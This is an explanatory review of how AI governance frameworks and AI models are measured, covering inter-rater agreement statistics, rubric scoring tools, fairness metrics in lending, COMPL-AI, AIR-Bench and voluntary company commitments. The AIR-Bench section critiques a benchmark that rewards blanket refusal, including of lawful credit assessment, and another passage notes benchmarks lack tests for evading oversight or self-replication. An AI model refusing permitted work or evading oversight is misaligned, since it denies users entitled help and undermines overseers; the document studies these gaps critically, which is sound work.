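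Averaged over the five models, similarity was highest for safety research and international cooperation. It was lowest for ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and scores also varied most between models in this category. The method gives a 0 both when documents conflict and when one doesn't mention the topic, so a low score may reflect a research agenda that leaves out watermarks rather than disagreement between governments.

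The models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average, a large error on a scale of 0 to 5. Giving every category a 2 without reading anything would have been off by about 1.1 points, so even the best model can have done only slightly better than that. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the models needed example scores and more detailed instructions. They recommend using several models together and having a person review the drafts. Their human check covered only two of the nine pairs, and they ran everything in Japanese.

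### How much the human scorers agree

A model can only be as accurate as the human judgements used to check it. Semitsu and colleagues report high agreement among their three researchers, based on a standard deviation of scores generally within 1. The results were more mixed under Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

For the British agenda and Biden's order, the second and third researchers gave the same score in 11 of the 15 categories, or 73%. To work out how often they would agree by chance, multiply how many times each of them used a given score:

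| Score | Second researcher | Third researcher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 54. Dividing by 15 × 15 gives 0.24, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 0.65, which is reasonable agreement. But the first and second researchers matched in only five categories, and their kappa is 0.18.

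Plain kappa is strict here because it treats scores of 3 and 2 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 5 and 0. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the first and second researchers, it is 0.48 if disagreement is measured as the distance between two scores, and 0.70 if it is measured as the square of that distance, which gives more weight to large gaps. The same 15 pairs of scores can therefore look like poor, moderate or good agreement, and anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can choose the most flattering one.

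Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, works with any number of coders. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) used it when six people with legal training judged whether extracts from technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. Alpha was 0.651, too low for strong conclusions according to the paper. Two of the six leaned in opposite directions, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. That increase doesn't show which of the six read the law correctly.

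Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, so it does not drop sharply when nearly every document gets the same label. AC1 would be about 0.85 in the earlier invented example about transparency, where kappa was 0.48. AGORA's annotators reached an AC1 of 0.83 in a test on 21 documents, with individual codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. This is good agreement, but it is not directly comparable with a kappa of 0.83.

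Coders also find some questions easier than others. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labelled 101 pairs of passages about the regulation of medicines and other life sciences as agreeing, diverging or silent. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for silence but about 0.8 for the other two labels. Semitsu and colleagues could probably add a separate label for silence with little extra work, and it would make their zeros much easier to interpret.

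### Scoring a bill against a rubric

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores one document at a time to help legislators see which goals a bill emphasises, without judging whether the bill is good. The goals are safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

Each goal has a rubric, a weighted list of items a policy might contain. The rubrics contain 31 items in total. In the safety rubric, testing counts for 25%. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight count for 15% each, and whistleblower protection, outside audits and physical safety count for 10% each. The team developed the rubrics from 91 policies, nearly all American, and interviews with 24 experts.

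A program scores a document roughly like this:

1. It cuts the text into pieces of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50.
2. An embedding model turns every piece, and the definition of every rubric item, into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program compares the lists using cosine similarity, which is a·b / (|a||b|). With lists of only two numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 1) would score 4/5, or 0.8.
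4. For each rubric item it keeps the best-matching piece, so one paragraph about audits is not lost in a long law.
5. It uses the weights to combine the items into a score out of 100 for each goal.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, scored 50.3 for antitrust and 39.2 for industrial policy. The team also asked six commercial language models for scores based on the rubric. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, and xAI's Grok 4.1 gave it 100 and 0. Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models tend to detect only a law's main theme, while their own tool also detects its secondary provisions.

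Another explanation is that their tool gives almost everything a middling score. The AI section of an American defence law scored 49.3 on antitrust, only one point less than the Digital Markets Act. DeepSeek's model gave the defence section 0, which seems closer to the truth. Most of the tool's similarity scores fall between 40 and 65, and the team concedes that embedding models can compress scores into a narrow range. The 20 documents the team chose as examples of safety policy scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). The team sees this overlap as a finding about AI policy, since cybersecurity belongs to both goals. That is partly right, but a tool that could not distinguish the two goals would produce the same scores.

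The relative scores are more useful. For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest score was for the goal the team had already filed the document under. This test favours the tool, because the same documents had helped to shape the rubrics. The team then tried 883 documents from AGORA. The tool, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 sorted them in broadly similar proportions, except in the split between safety and national security. The team spot-checked the results against AGORA's tags, but it reports no scores from people who read the documents and applied the rubric.

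The commercial models' scores also differed from each other. Given the same defence law, rubric and prompt, Gemini scored national security at 71.3 and DeepSeek at 38.75. The prompt imitated what a busy policy analyst might type, and the team did not test how much other wordings would change the scores. An analyst who uses one model and one prompt therefore cannot tell how much of the score reflects the law rather than the model or the wording.

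### Scoring a country's rules together

A country's best-known AI law can be misleading on its own, because its details may be in later guidance and its enforcement may depend on an agency with no budget. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring a country's whole portfolio of official documents. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU for comparison.

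Human evaluators list every document in force or adopted by a set date, then look for provisions under 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefit. Each criterion has sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 (absent) through 3 (a concrete but incomplete provision) to 5 (fully specified), citing the text that supports the score. If they cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because nobody has translated the guidance, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This is fairer than giving it a 1, which would lower a country's average because it published in a language the evaluators can't read.

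One sub-criterion is legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act are binding statutes, so each would get a 5. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is detailed but voluntary, so it would get a 2, though it could still score higher than either statute on how clearly it describes a practice. Penalties need a separate score because statutes differ in the penalties they impose. Japan's 2025 AI law, also a statute, has no fines for companies, and the government can only request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance.

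This separation improves on the earlier reviews, which counted a law and a company's web page equally. It also avoids a weakness in the other two 2026 methods. Carvão and colleagues' tool measures how close a passage is to a topic, so it may give similar scores to passages that require audits, suggest them or grant exemptions from them. Semitsu and colleagues' models can describe differences in strength in their written comparisons, but the similarity scale doesn't score legal force separately.

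However, legal force has almost no effect on the scorecard's overall result. Each category counts for 20%, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for 3.3%. Legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria within enforceability, so it counts for at most 0.83%. The three-point gap in legal force between South Korea and Singapore would change the total by no more than 0.025 points on a five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the category results, but newspapers and ministers will probably look at the total.

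The paper contains no full set of scores, so nobody knows yet how the eight would compare or whether evaluators would agree. It does set good rules for scoring them. Evaluators should score independently, calculate weighted kappa or alpha before discussing their differences, state their weights in advance, and keep the original scores. The paper also warns that the scorecard rewards what governments write down. It could underrate an informal practice that works and overrate a careful law that nobody enforces.

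### The values inside a rubric

Deciding what a rubric contains is a value choice, like the ones the rubric is meant to compare. Semitsu and colleagues, who work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, base their 15 categories on its map of safety activities. Fairness ranks high in every large review done by hand, but it has no category here. It appears as a keyword under transparency, so the results would not separately show even a complete disagreement between two governments about discrimination.

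Carvão and colleagues are unusually open about the problem. They began with ten possible goals and kept five, leaving out labour and copyright among others. They define industrial policy as strengthening American competitiveness, which would poorly suit the African strategies that put development first. The weights also affect how bills rank. In an invented example, one bill scores 60 for testing and 40 for whistleblower protection, another scores 40 and 60, and they are otherwise equal. The first bill leads by three points under the team's weights of 25% for testing and 10% for whistleblower protection, but trails by three if those weights are swapped. Experts consulted by the team found the weights too abstract to criticise numerically.

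Equal weights don't avoid the problem. In Prabhakar and colleagues' scorecard, economic growth is one of five criteria in its category, so it counts for 4% of the total, slightly more than enforceability does. A government that protected people well would still lose points if it saw no reason to subsidise AI.

Both teams answer that they publish their choices, so anyone who disagrees can change the weights and recalculate the scores. This works well for researchers but helps less when an official receives only a chart. Changing the weights also can't correct earlier choices, such as leaving a goal out of the rubric.

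### Dividing the work between people and models

Language models are most useful when there are too many comparisons for people to make. Comparing every pair of 200 documents under 15 categories would take 298,500 scores. A model could produce them quickly and redo them whenever a law changed. The scorecard is much slower, but it lets a second evaluator check each score against the provision cited for it, which a count of principles does not allow.

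A language model that classifies documents quickly can also repeat the same mistake across many of them. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents from AGORA. The results placed "governance failure" among the most covered risks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now warns that the model misinterpreted that category and that nobody should rely on the result. Using several models, as Semitsu and colleagues suggest, helps when they make different mistakes, but not when they all misread a term the same way.

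People who code documents by hand can change their categories as they read, as Jobin and colleagues did. A model with a fixed list has to put an unfamiliar idea, such as Kenya's "data colonialism", into the closest category or leave it out. Lawyers can also notice that an exception in one article cancels a duty in another, which a program that compares 200-word passages will often miss.

To find out how many frameworks give people a right to appeal, for instance, researchers could have several models search for every passage that might contain one. Two lawyers could then mark each passage as a duty, a recommendation or an exemption. They would also need to read some documents in which the models had found nothing, because the results would not show which passages the models had missed.

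## Can a value be measured without changing it?

A regulator enforcing a fair lending law has to find out whether a particular bank lends fairly. This usually requires a metric, and any metric covers only part of what people mean by fairness. Critics of AI metrics worry that the bank will then meet the metric and neglect the rest.

### One lender and four measures

The World Economic Forum uses credit scoring as one example of turning a value into a requirement. The value is fairness and the norm is non-discrimination. To meet the requirement, developers train the system on data from varied demographic groups, audit it for bias, and calculate metrics such as the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Validation means continuing to analyse the audits and metrics.

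The white paper raises the question of how much bias is acceptable but sets no threshold for the ratio, stating only that validation needs "societal agreement". In 1978, American regulators adopted such a threshold for hiring. Under this four-fifths rule, they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for the same loan. The figures are invented, and they show whether the applicants who were refused would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

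| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved and default | 100 | 40 |

Four common measures give these results:

- **Approval rates.** The lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.4.
- **Repayment among approved applicants.** It is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 and 160 of 200).
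- **Approval among those who would repay.** It is also 80% in both groups.
- **Approval among those who would not repay.** The lender approves 100 of 500 such people in group A, or 20%, and 40 of 800 in group B, or 5%.

The lender can truthfully say that reliable borrowers in both groups are equally likely to get a loan. A campaigner for group B can truthfully reply that the ratio is half the American threshold and that an unreliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one from group B.

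Raising the ratio to 0.8 would make another measure worse. If the lender still approved 500 people from group A, it would have to approve 400 from group B. Only 200 people in group B would repay, so at least half of the 400 would default. The lender could instead cut its approvals in group A to 250, but then at most half of that group's reliable borrowers would get a loan, compared with 80% in group B.

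The lender could also raise the ratio without approving more applicants. Suppose it adds an online check that discourages 600 people in group B from applying, all of whom it would have refused. It then approves 200 of the remaining 400 applicants in group B, or 50%, and the ratio rises from 0.4 to 1. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

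### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, known as the base rate. Let R be the share of approved applicants who repay, T the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and F the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. In the terms of the loan example, her identity is:

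F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/R × T

Approved applicants who repay make up p × T of the group. For each of them, (1 − R)/R approved applicants default, which is one for every four in this example. Multiplying p × T by (1 − R)/R gives the approved defaulters as a share of the group, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives them as a share of everyone who would default.

For group A, F is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. F differs because the lender has made R and T equal in the two groups while their base rates differ. If the lender approves anyone who would repay, F can be equal only if every approved applicant repays, which makes F zero in both groups.

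Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

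Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 about scores, as opposed to yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions, which for the lender would be:

- **Calibration.** Of the people in either group who get a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for repayers.** People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
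- **Balance for defaulters.** People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If repayers average y and defaulters average x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = p(1 − y)/(1 − p). With y at 0.7 in both groups, defaulters would average 0.3 in group A and 0.075 in group B. When the base rates differ, the two groups can share the same y and the same x only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

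These results do not prove that fair lending is impossible, because someone may have good reasons to care about only one of the conditions. But a better algorithm would not satisfy everyone. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the people who would repay, 500 in one group and 200 in the other, and its disparate impact ratio would still be 0.4.

Which measure to prefer depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If past discrimination left them with lower wages or more expensive debts, a lender that treats the base rate as a neutral fact passes the injustice on. But approving people who will default can ruin them. Smaller loans or lower interest might do more good by enabling more people to repay, but a lender would not learn this from any of the four measures.

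### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to a score

Researchers can count the outcomes of credit decisions, but a general-purpose chatbot does thousands of different things. They therefore test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In 2024, two groups built benchmarks directly from policy documents.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) collects the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and sorts them under the six ethical principles in the Act's preamble. It then restates the requirements as properties that AI researchers already study, and chooses existing benchmarks for each property.

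For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors. The team turned this into "robustness and predictability". One test for this changes the spelling, dialect or wording of general knowledge questions and measures how much worse the model does.

They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, scoring each from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo did best overall with 0.84, and the lowest score was 0.72. The models are now old, so the ranking matters less than what the scores contain:

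- **Human agency and oversight** has no test. The team reasoned that this principle concerns society and the whole system, and so places no technical requirement on the underlying model.
- **Explainability** has no test either, because the team found no adequate tool for explaining a language model's output or measuring how well it can be explained.
- **Corrigibility** has no test because it lacks a clear technical definition. The passage of the Act that the team cites is about whether an outcome, such as a refused loan, is easy to correct. Alignment researchers use the same word for a system that lets people correct or shut it down.
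- **Privacy** has a test, but every model got a perfect score. The test checks whether a model has memorised particular people's details, and the team didn't have most of the models' training data, so it had to guess which details to look for.
- **Traceability** has a planned test, but every model got 0 because none came with a built-in watermark for its text.

Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the privacy and copyright tests largely ineffective, but both tests still count towards the total. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 is its average score across five principles, including a 1.00 for privacy and data governance. Without that principle, its average would be 0.80. A careless reader could take the higher number as evidence that the model protects privacy.

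The overall score is a simple average because, the team argues, the Act never ranks its requirements. But requirements can be unranked without being interchangeable. In an average, a gain of 0.1 on fairness cancels a loss of 0.1 on privacy, which nothing in the Act allows.

The fairness tests are narrow too. One measures how much a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex, and the other compares the recommendations it gives to people with different protected characteristics. Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. These scores are useful evidence of a problem, but a bank would still need to test its own lending decisions and choose among the four measures.

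### AIR-Bench: counting refusals

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, used more documents but a single kind of test. The work had four steps:

1. Researchers read 8 government regulations from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from 9 companies. They sorted the risks in them into 314 specific categories.
2. Language models drafted risky requests for each category, and people revised them. GPT-4o then rewrote the requests in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority. The final set has 5,694 requests.
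3. The team put the requests to 22 models.
4. GPT-4o judged the answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for help with the request, even help with an ethical warning attached.

The main result is the refusal rate, the share of answers scored 1. It ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's judgements matched people's well, with a kappa of 0.86.

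In one of the requests, the model must decide whether a customer with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 is eligible for a $50,000 loan. A model that refuses gets full marks. The scoring does not compare decisions for applicants from different groups, so it cannot show whether the model would lend fairly.

The law also doesn't require refusal here. The EU's AI Act lets banks use AI to assess creditworthiness, but treats these systems as high-risk and attaches conditions. Zeng and colleagues grouped the uses the Act bans with those it regulates as high-risk. They found that even the Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of requests in these categories, which they described as a significant gap. That criticism is fair where the use is illegal, but a refusal rate is weak evidence of compliance where the use is legal under conditions.

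A model that refused every question would score 100%, because the benchmark has no penalty for refusing. The team concedes that complete refusal may not be ideal. China's standard, by contrast, sets both a 90% threshold for acceptable answers and a limit on refusals.

The benchmark is better at showing whether companies follow their own policies. OpenAI removed its rule on military uses in January 2024, and its newer GPT-3.5 models refused fewer than 10% of requests for such uses. But a company can also score better against its own policy by deleting the rules its models break. The team suggests that some policies may need revision to reflect what models can do.

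### What safety scores leave out

Many benchmarks have similar gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them. About 81% test only for risks that researchers already know and have defined, and 79% reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. Just 38% base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, so COMPL-AI and AIR-Bench are better grounded than most.

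Yu and colleagues describe benchmark scores as proxies of proxies. A researcher first represents safety with a set of prompts, then represents the model's answers with a number. Each step can lose part of the value being measured. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, for instance, the harm people suffer may not fall by half.

Pass rates also don't reflect how often a problem comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the request is in real conversations. In an invented example, a model fails on 5% of requests about a subject that comes up once in 1,000 conversations, and on 15% of requests about another that comes up 60 times. The second failure rate is three times the first, but users would encounter the second failure 180 times as often.

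A trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health shows how much it matters whether a benchmark measures the rate of inadequate answers or the total harm they could cause. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing a chatbot would want to know the rate, while a health ministry would want the estimate of total harm. That estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage and does not count actual injuries.

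*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A company therefore cannot demonstrate compliance by running only the popular public benchmarks, though specialised tests for such abilities exist.

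Developers' documentation also favours what is easy to measure. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 guidelines with ten published model cards. All ten cards explain the quality of the data and results, as eleven guidelines ask, but none explains how developers protect the privacy of people in the data, which seventeen guidelines ask for. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because developers already have accuracy figures from building the model, while a privacy section would take extra work.

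### Contested concepts

Better tests could fill many of these gaps, but some disagreements would remain. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concept" for ideas whose proper use people will always dispute. His examples included democracy and art. Such a concept expresses approval and has several parts, and people can reasonably disagree about which part matters most.

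Disagreement about what "fair" means is different from vagueness. People could settle what "tall" means by agreeing on a height, because little depends on it. But if a regulator declared that "fair" means a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8, people who think fairness means judging each applicant by the same standard would say the regulator had chosen the wrong definition, not accept that they had misused the word.

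Privacy is contested in the same way. In van de Poel's example of a health app, it could mean secrecy, control or appropriate sharing. COMPL-AI's privacy test, which looks for memorised personal details, comes closest to measuring secrecy. An app could pass it and still give users no say over who sees their records.

A contested value can still be worth measuring, because a concept with disputed boundaries can have clear cases. Nearly everyone would call a lender unfair if it charged one ethnic group double for the same loan on the same credit record, and a test for that practice would not have to settle what fairness is. Measurement is safest where rival definitions give the same verdict, because no measure is neutral when they disagree.

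### Values that conflict

Privacy and transparency could conflict even if everybody agreed on what they mean. If a lender explains a refusal by describing the most similar applicant it approved, the explanation may be helpful but reveal that applicant's finances. Giving only general reasons would protect that applicant's privacy but leave the refused applicant with less to challenge.

Testing for one value can also require another. COMPL-AI's privacy test was weak because the researchers couldn't see the training data, but publishing all of it would expose the people in it. A lender checking for fairness cannot calculate approval rates by ethnic group without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity, which many would rather not disclose. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias.

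There are several ways to handle such conflicts:

- **Weighing.** Give each value a weight and add up the scores. This always produces an answer, but enough transparency can then make up for any loss of privacy.
- **Minimum levels.** Require a certain standard on each value. This prevents one value from buying out another, but somebody must set the levels, and no system may meet them all.
- **Ranking.** Put one value first and consider the others only afterwards. This suits red lines better than ordinary cases, where a tiny gain in privacy could block a large gain in transparency.
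- **Redesign.** Look for a version that satisfies both values. The lender could tell an applicant which of her own circumstances would have changed the decision, and let an auditor inspect the full records in confidence.

Redesign is usually worth trying first, since the conflict may come from specifying the values too crudely. Confidential audits avoid much of the conflict between privacy and transparency, though the public then has to trust the auditor. No redesign can satisfy all the fairness measures at once when base rates differ, because that conflict is mathematical.

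### Choices that others can reopen

Defenders of measurement can accept most of this but reply that a measurement is legitimate if the people who choose it argue for their choice, record it and let others revise it. The World Economic Forum's call for auditable steps supports part of this argument.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) applies the idea to the AI Act by turning its technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 criteria that software can check. It publishes the code, thresholds and proxies, so an engineer who thinks a threshold is wrong can find it and propose another. It uses eight measures of unfairness and warns that they will miss any bias they do not cover. It also says that a "failure" means a gap relative to its own reading of the law, which reasonable people may dispute. The method has been tried on only two systems so far.

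Official statistics offer some support for this approach. People disagree about who counts as unemployed, so the US government publishes six measures every month, from narrow to broad, and labels one of them the official rate. Few people think the official rate captures everything bad about being out of work, but it is still useful.

The lender could similarly publish all the measures it can calculate, including the ratio of 0.4, and say which one it aims to equalise and why. It might argue that reliable borrowers should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It would then have to explain how it estimated which refused applicants would have repaid, and why it rejected equal approval rates. Critics could check the estimates or argue that the lender had ignored the causes of the difference in repayment.

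Refusing to measure has drawbacks too. A loan officer who relies on personal judgement also applies some idea of fairness, but nobody can inspect it. Without approval rates, people in group B might suspect discrimination but couldn't show a pattern.

Still, a well-documented choice can be a bad one, and the lender has an incentive to choose a measure it already passes. Laux and his colleagues doubted that standards committees have the authority to make moral choices for the public, and a lender has even less. The right to object also does little for applicants who cannot get the data or pay a statistician. Yu and colleagues suggest involving affected communities in revising benchmarks, and treating systematic disagreement between demographic groups as information about whose values a test favours. This would help if someone has to respond to what the communities say.

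Revising a measure also has drawbacks. A lender that changes its measure every year can hide a decline, so it should keep publishing the old figures alongside the new ones. Once a harmonised standard includes a measure, companies that follow the standard have a reason to resist changing the measure. A standard on fairness should therefore set a date for reviewing its measures and thresholds, and give borrowers a formal role in the review.

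## Do frameworks change what developers do?

A convincing way to test whether a framework changes behaviour is to randomly choose who reads it, then compare what the two groups do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. Most of the other evidence comes from a weaker test, which compares what companies promised with what they later published.

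### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara and colleagues recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. All imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

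The participants then considered 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, the developer could either download company data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay later at work. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code chose to stay, as did 47 of the 56 who didn't see it, which is 84% of each group.

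The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out the few students who had barely looked at the material.

However, each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a single dilemma. For example, on a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −6 to +31 points, so the code might have made no difference or quite a large one. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

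The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment shows that the code added little to a general appeal to ethics, not that codes do nothing. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. In other fields, several studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

The result applies only partly to the OECD's principles or the EU's AI Act. Each developer in the experiment read a document and made a choice alone. An institutional framework can also work through a manager who has to approve a release, a customer who asks for documentation or a regulator who can impose a fine, and the experiment tested none of these. The result counts most against the hope that developers will behave better just from reading good principles, which fits Mittelstadt's argument that principles need institutions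 to support them.

One incidental finding may be more useful to people who train developers. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and none of them said they would write similar software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to write it. The study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so the more conscientious ones may simply have followed the news more closely.

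### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept them.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

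The two researchers gave the same score 76% of the time. If each gave a 1 about as often as 1 appears in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. That makes Cohen's kappa roughly 0.51, which is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, a company's commitment to "protect children" could mean stopping its model from producing abusive images or monitoring how young children use it.

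OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, and the average was 53%. The commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% |
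| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for the security of model weights because Palantir's score differs between the text and the tables. The score is 0% in one and 100% in the other, which accounts for the whole difference between the two figures.

The top score, for watermarking, is inflated because the commitment covers audio and images, and companies that make neither got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them still averaged about 84%. On the other commitments, companies did best where they had commercial reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. None met the indicator on helping citizens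 understand AI.

A low score can also mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company has good reasons not to describe exactly how it protects its model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

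The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The commitments may have had more effect on the first group, or the companies that already behaved this way may have signed first. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation because both groups had more than 15 months to act.

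A promise to produce a document by a set date is easier to trace. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further commitments, including one to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published one that month, although xAI's was a draft. The deadline probably helped prompt these documents without creating a common standard of safety, since the frameworks differ greatly in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of 12 companies. On transparency, Microsoft got 90%, while four companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI, got 10%.

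### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on how they keep their commitments. The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, had already set up a similar system. In 2023 it agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary system for reporting on it.

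A participating organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections. They cover how it identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about those systems, who is responsible internally, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it does, and how it tries to benefit society. The questions call for explanations, not just a yes or no. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, answering takes about three to four hours. That keeps the burden low but leaves too little time for much new safety work, so the report can only describe work already done.

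*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studies the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Japanese organisations submitted nine, American organisations seven, Canadian and German organisations two each, and organisations from four other countries one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round.

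The reports are hard to compare. They range from 9 to 60 pages, and thirteen describe the whole company's practices, one focuses on particular models, and ten do some of both. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of another organisation's model. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might therefore find a policy on bias from one and a description of a single product from the other, with no common measure to compare them.

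Bogen and colleagues nevertheless found that reporting had some value inside companies. It can push an organisation to improve weak procedures and get departments of a larger company to talk to one another. A framework with no penalties could plausibly change conduct in this way. However, the evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews, and researchers have not compared the same companies' products before and after they reported. Some participants also objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed scoring or ranking the reports, which would have made the reports more useful to outsiders.

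The OECD has since introduced a second version to attract more kinds of organisation. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that reporting remains voluntary and that nobody checks the answers.

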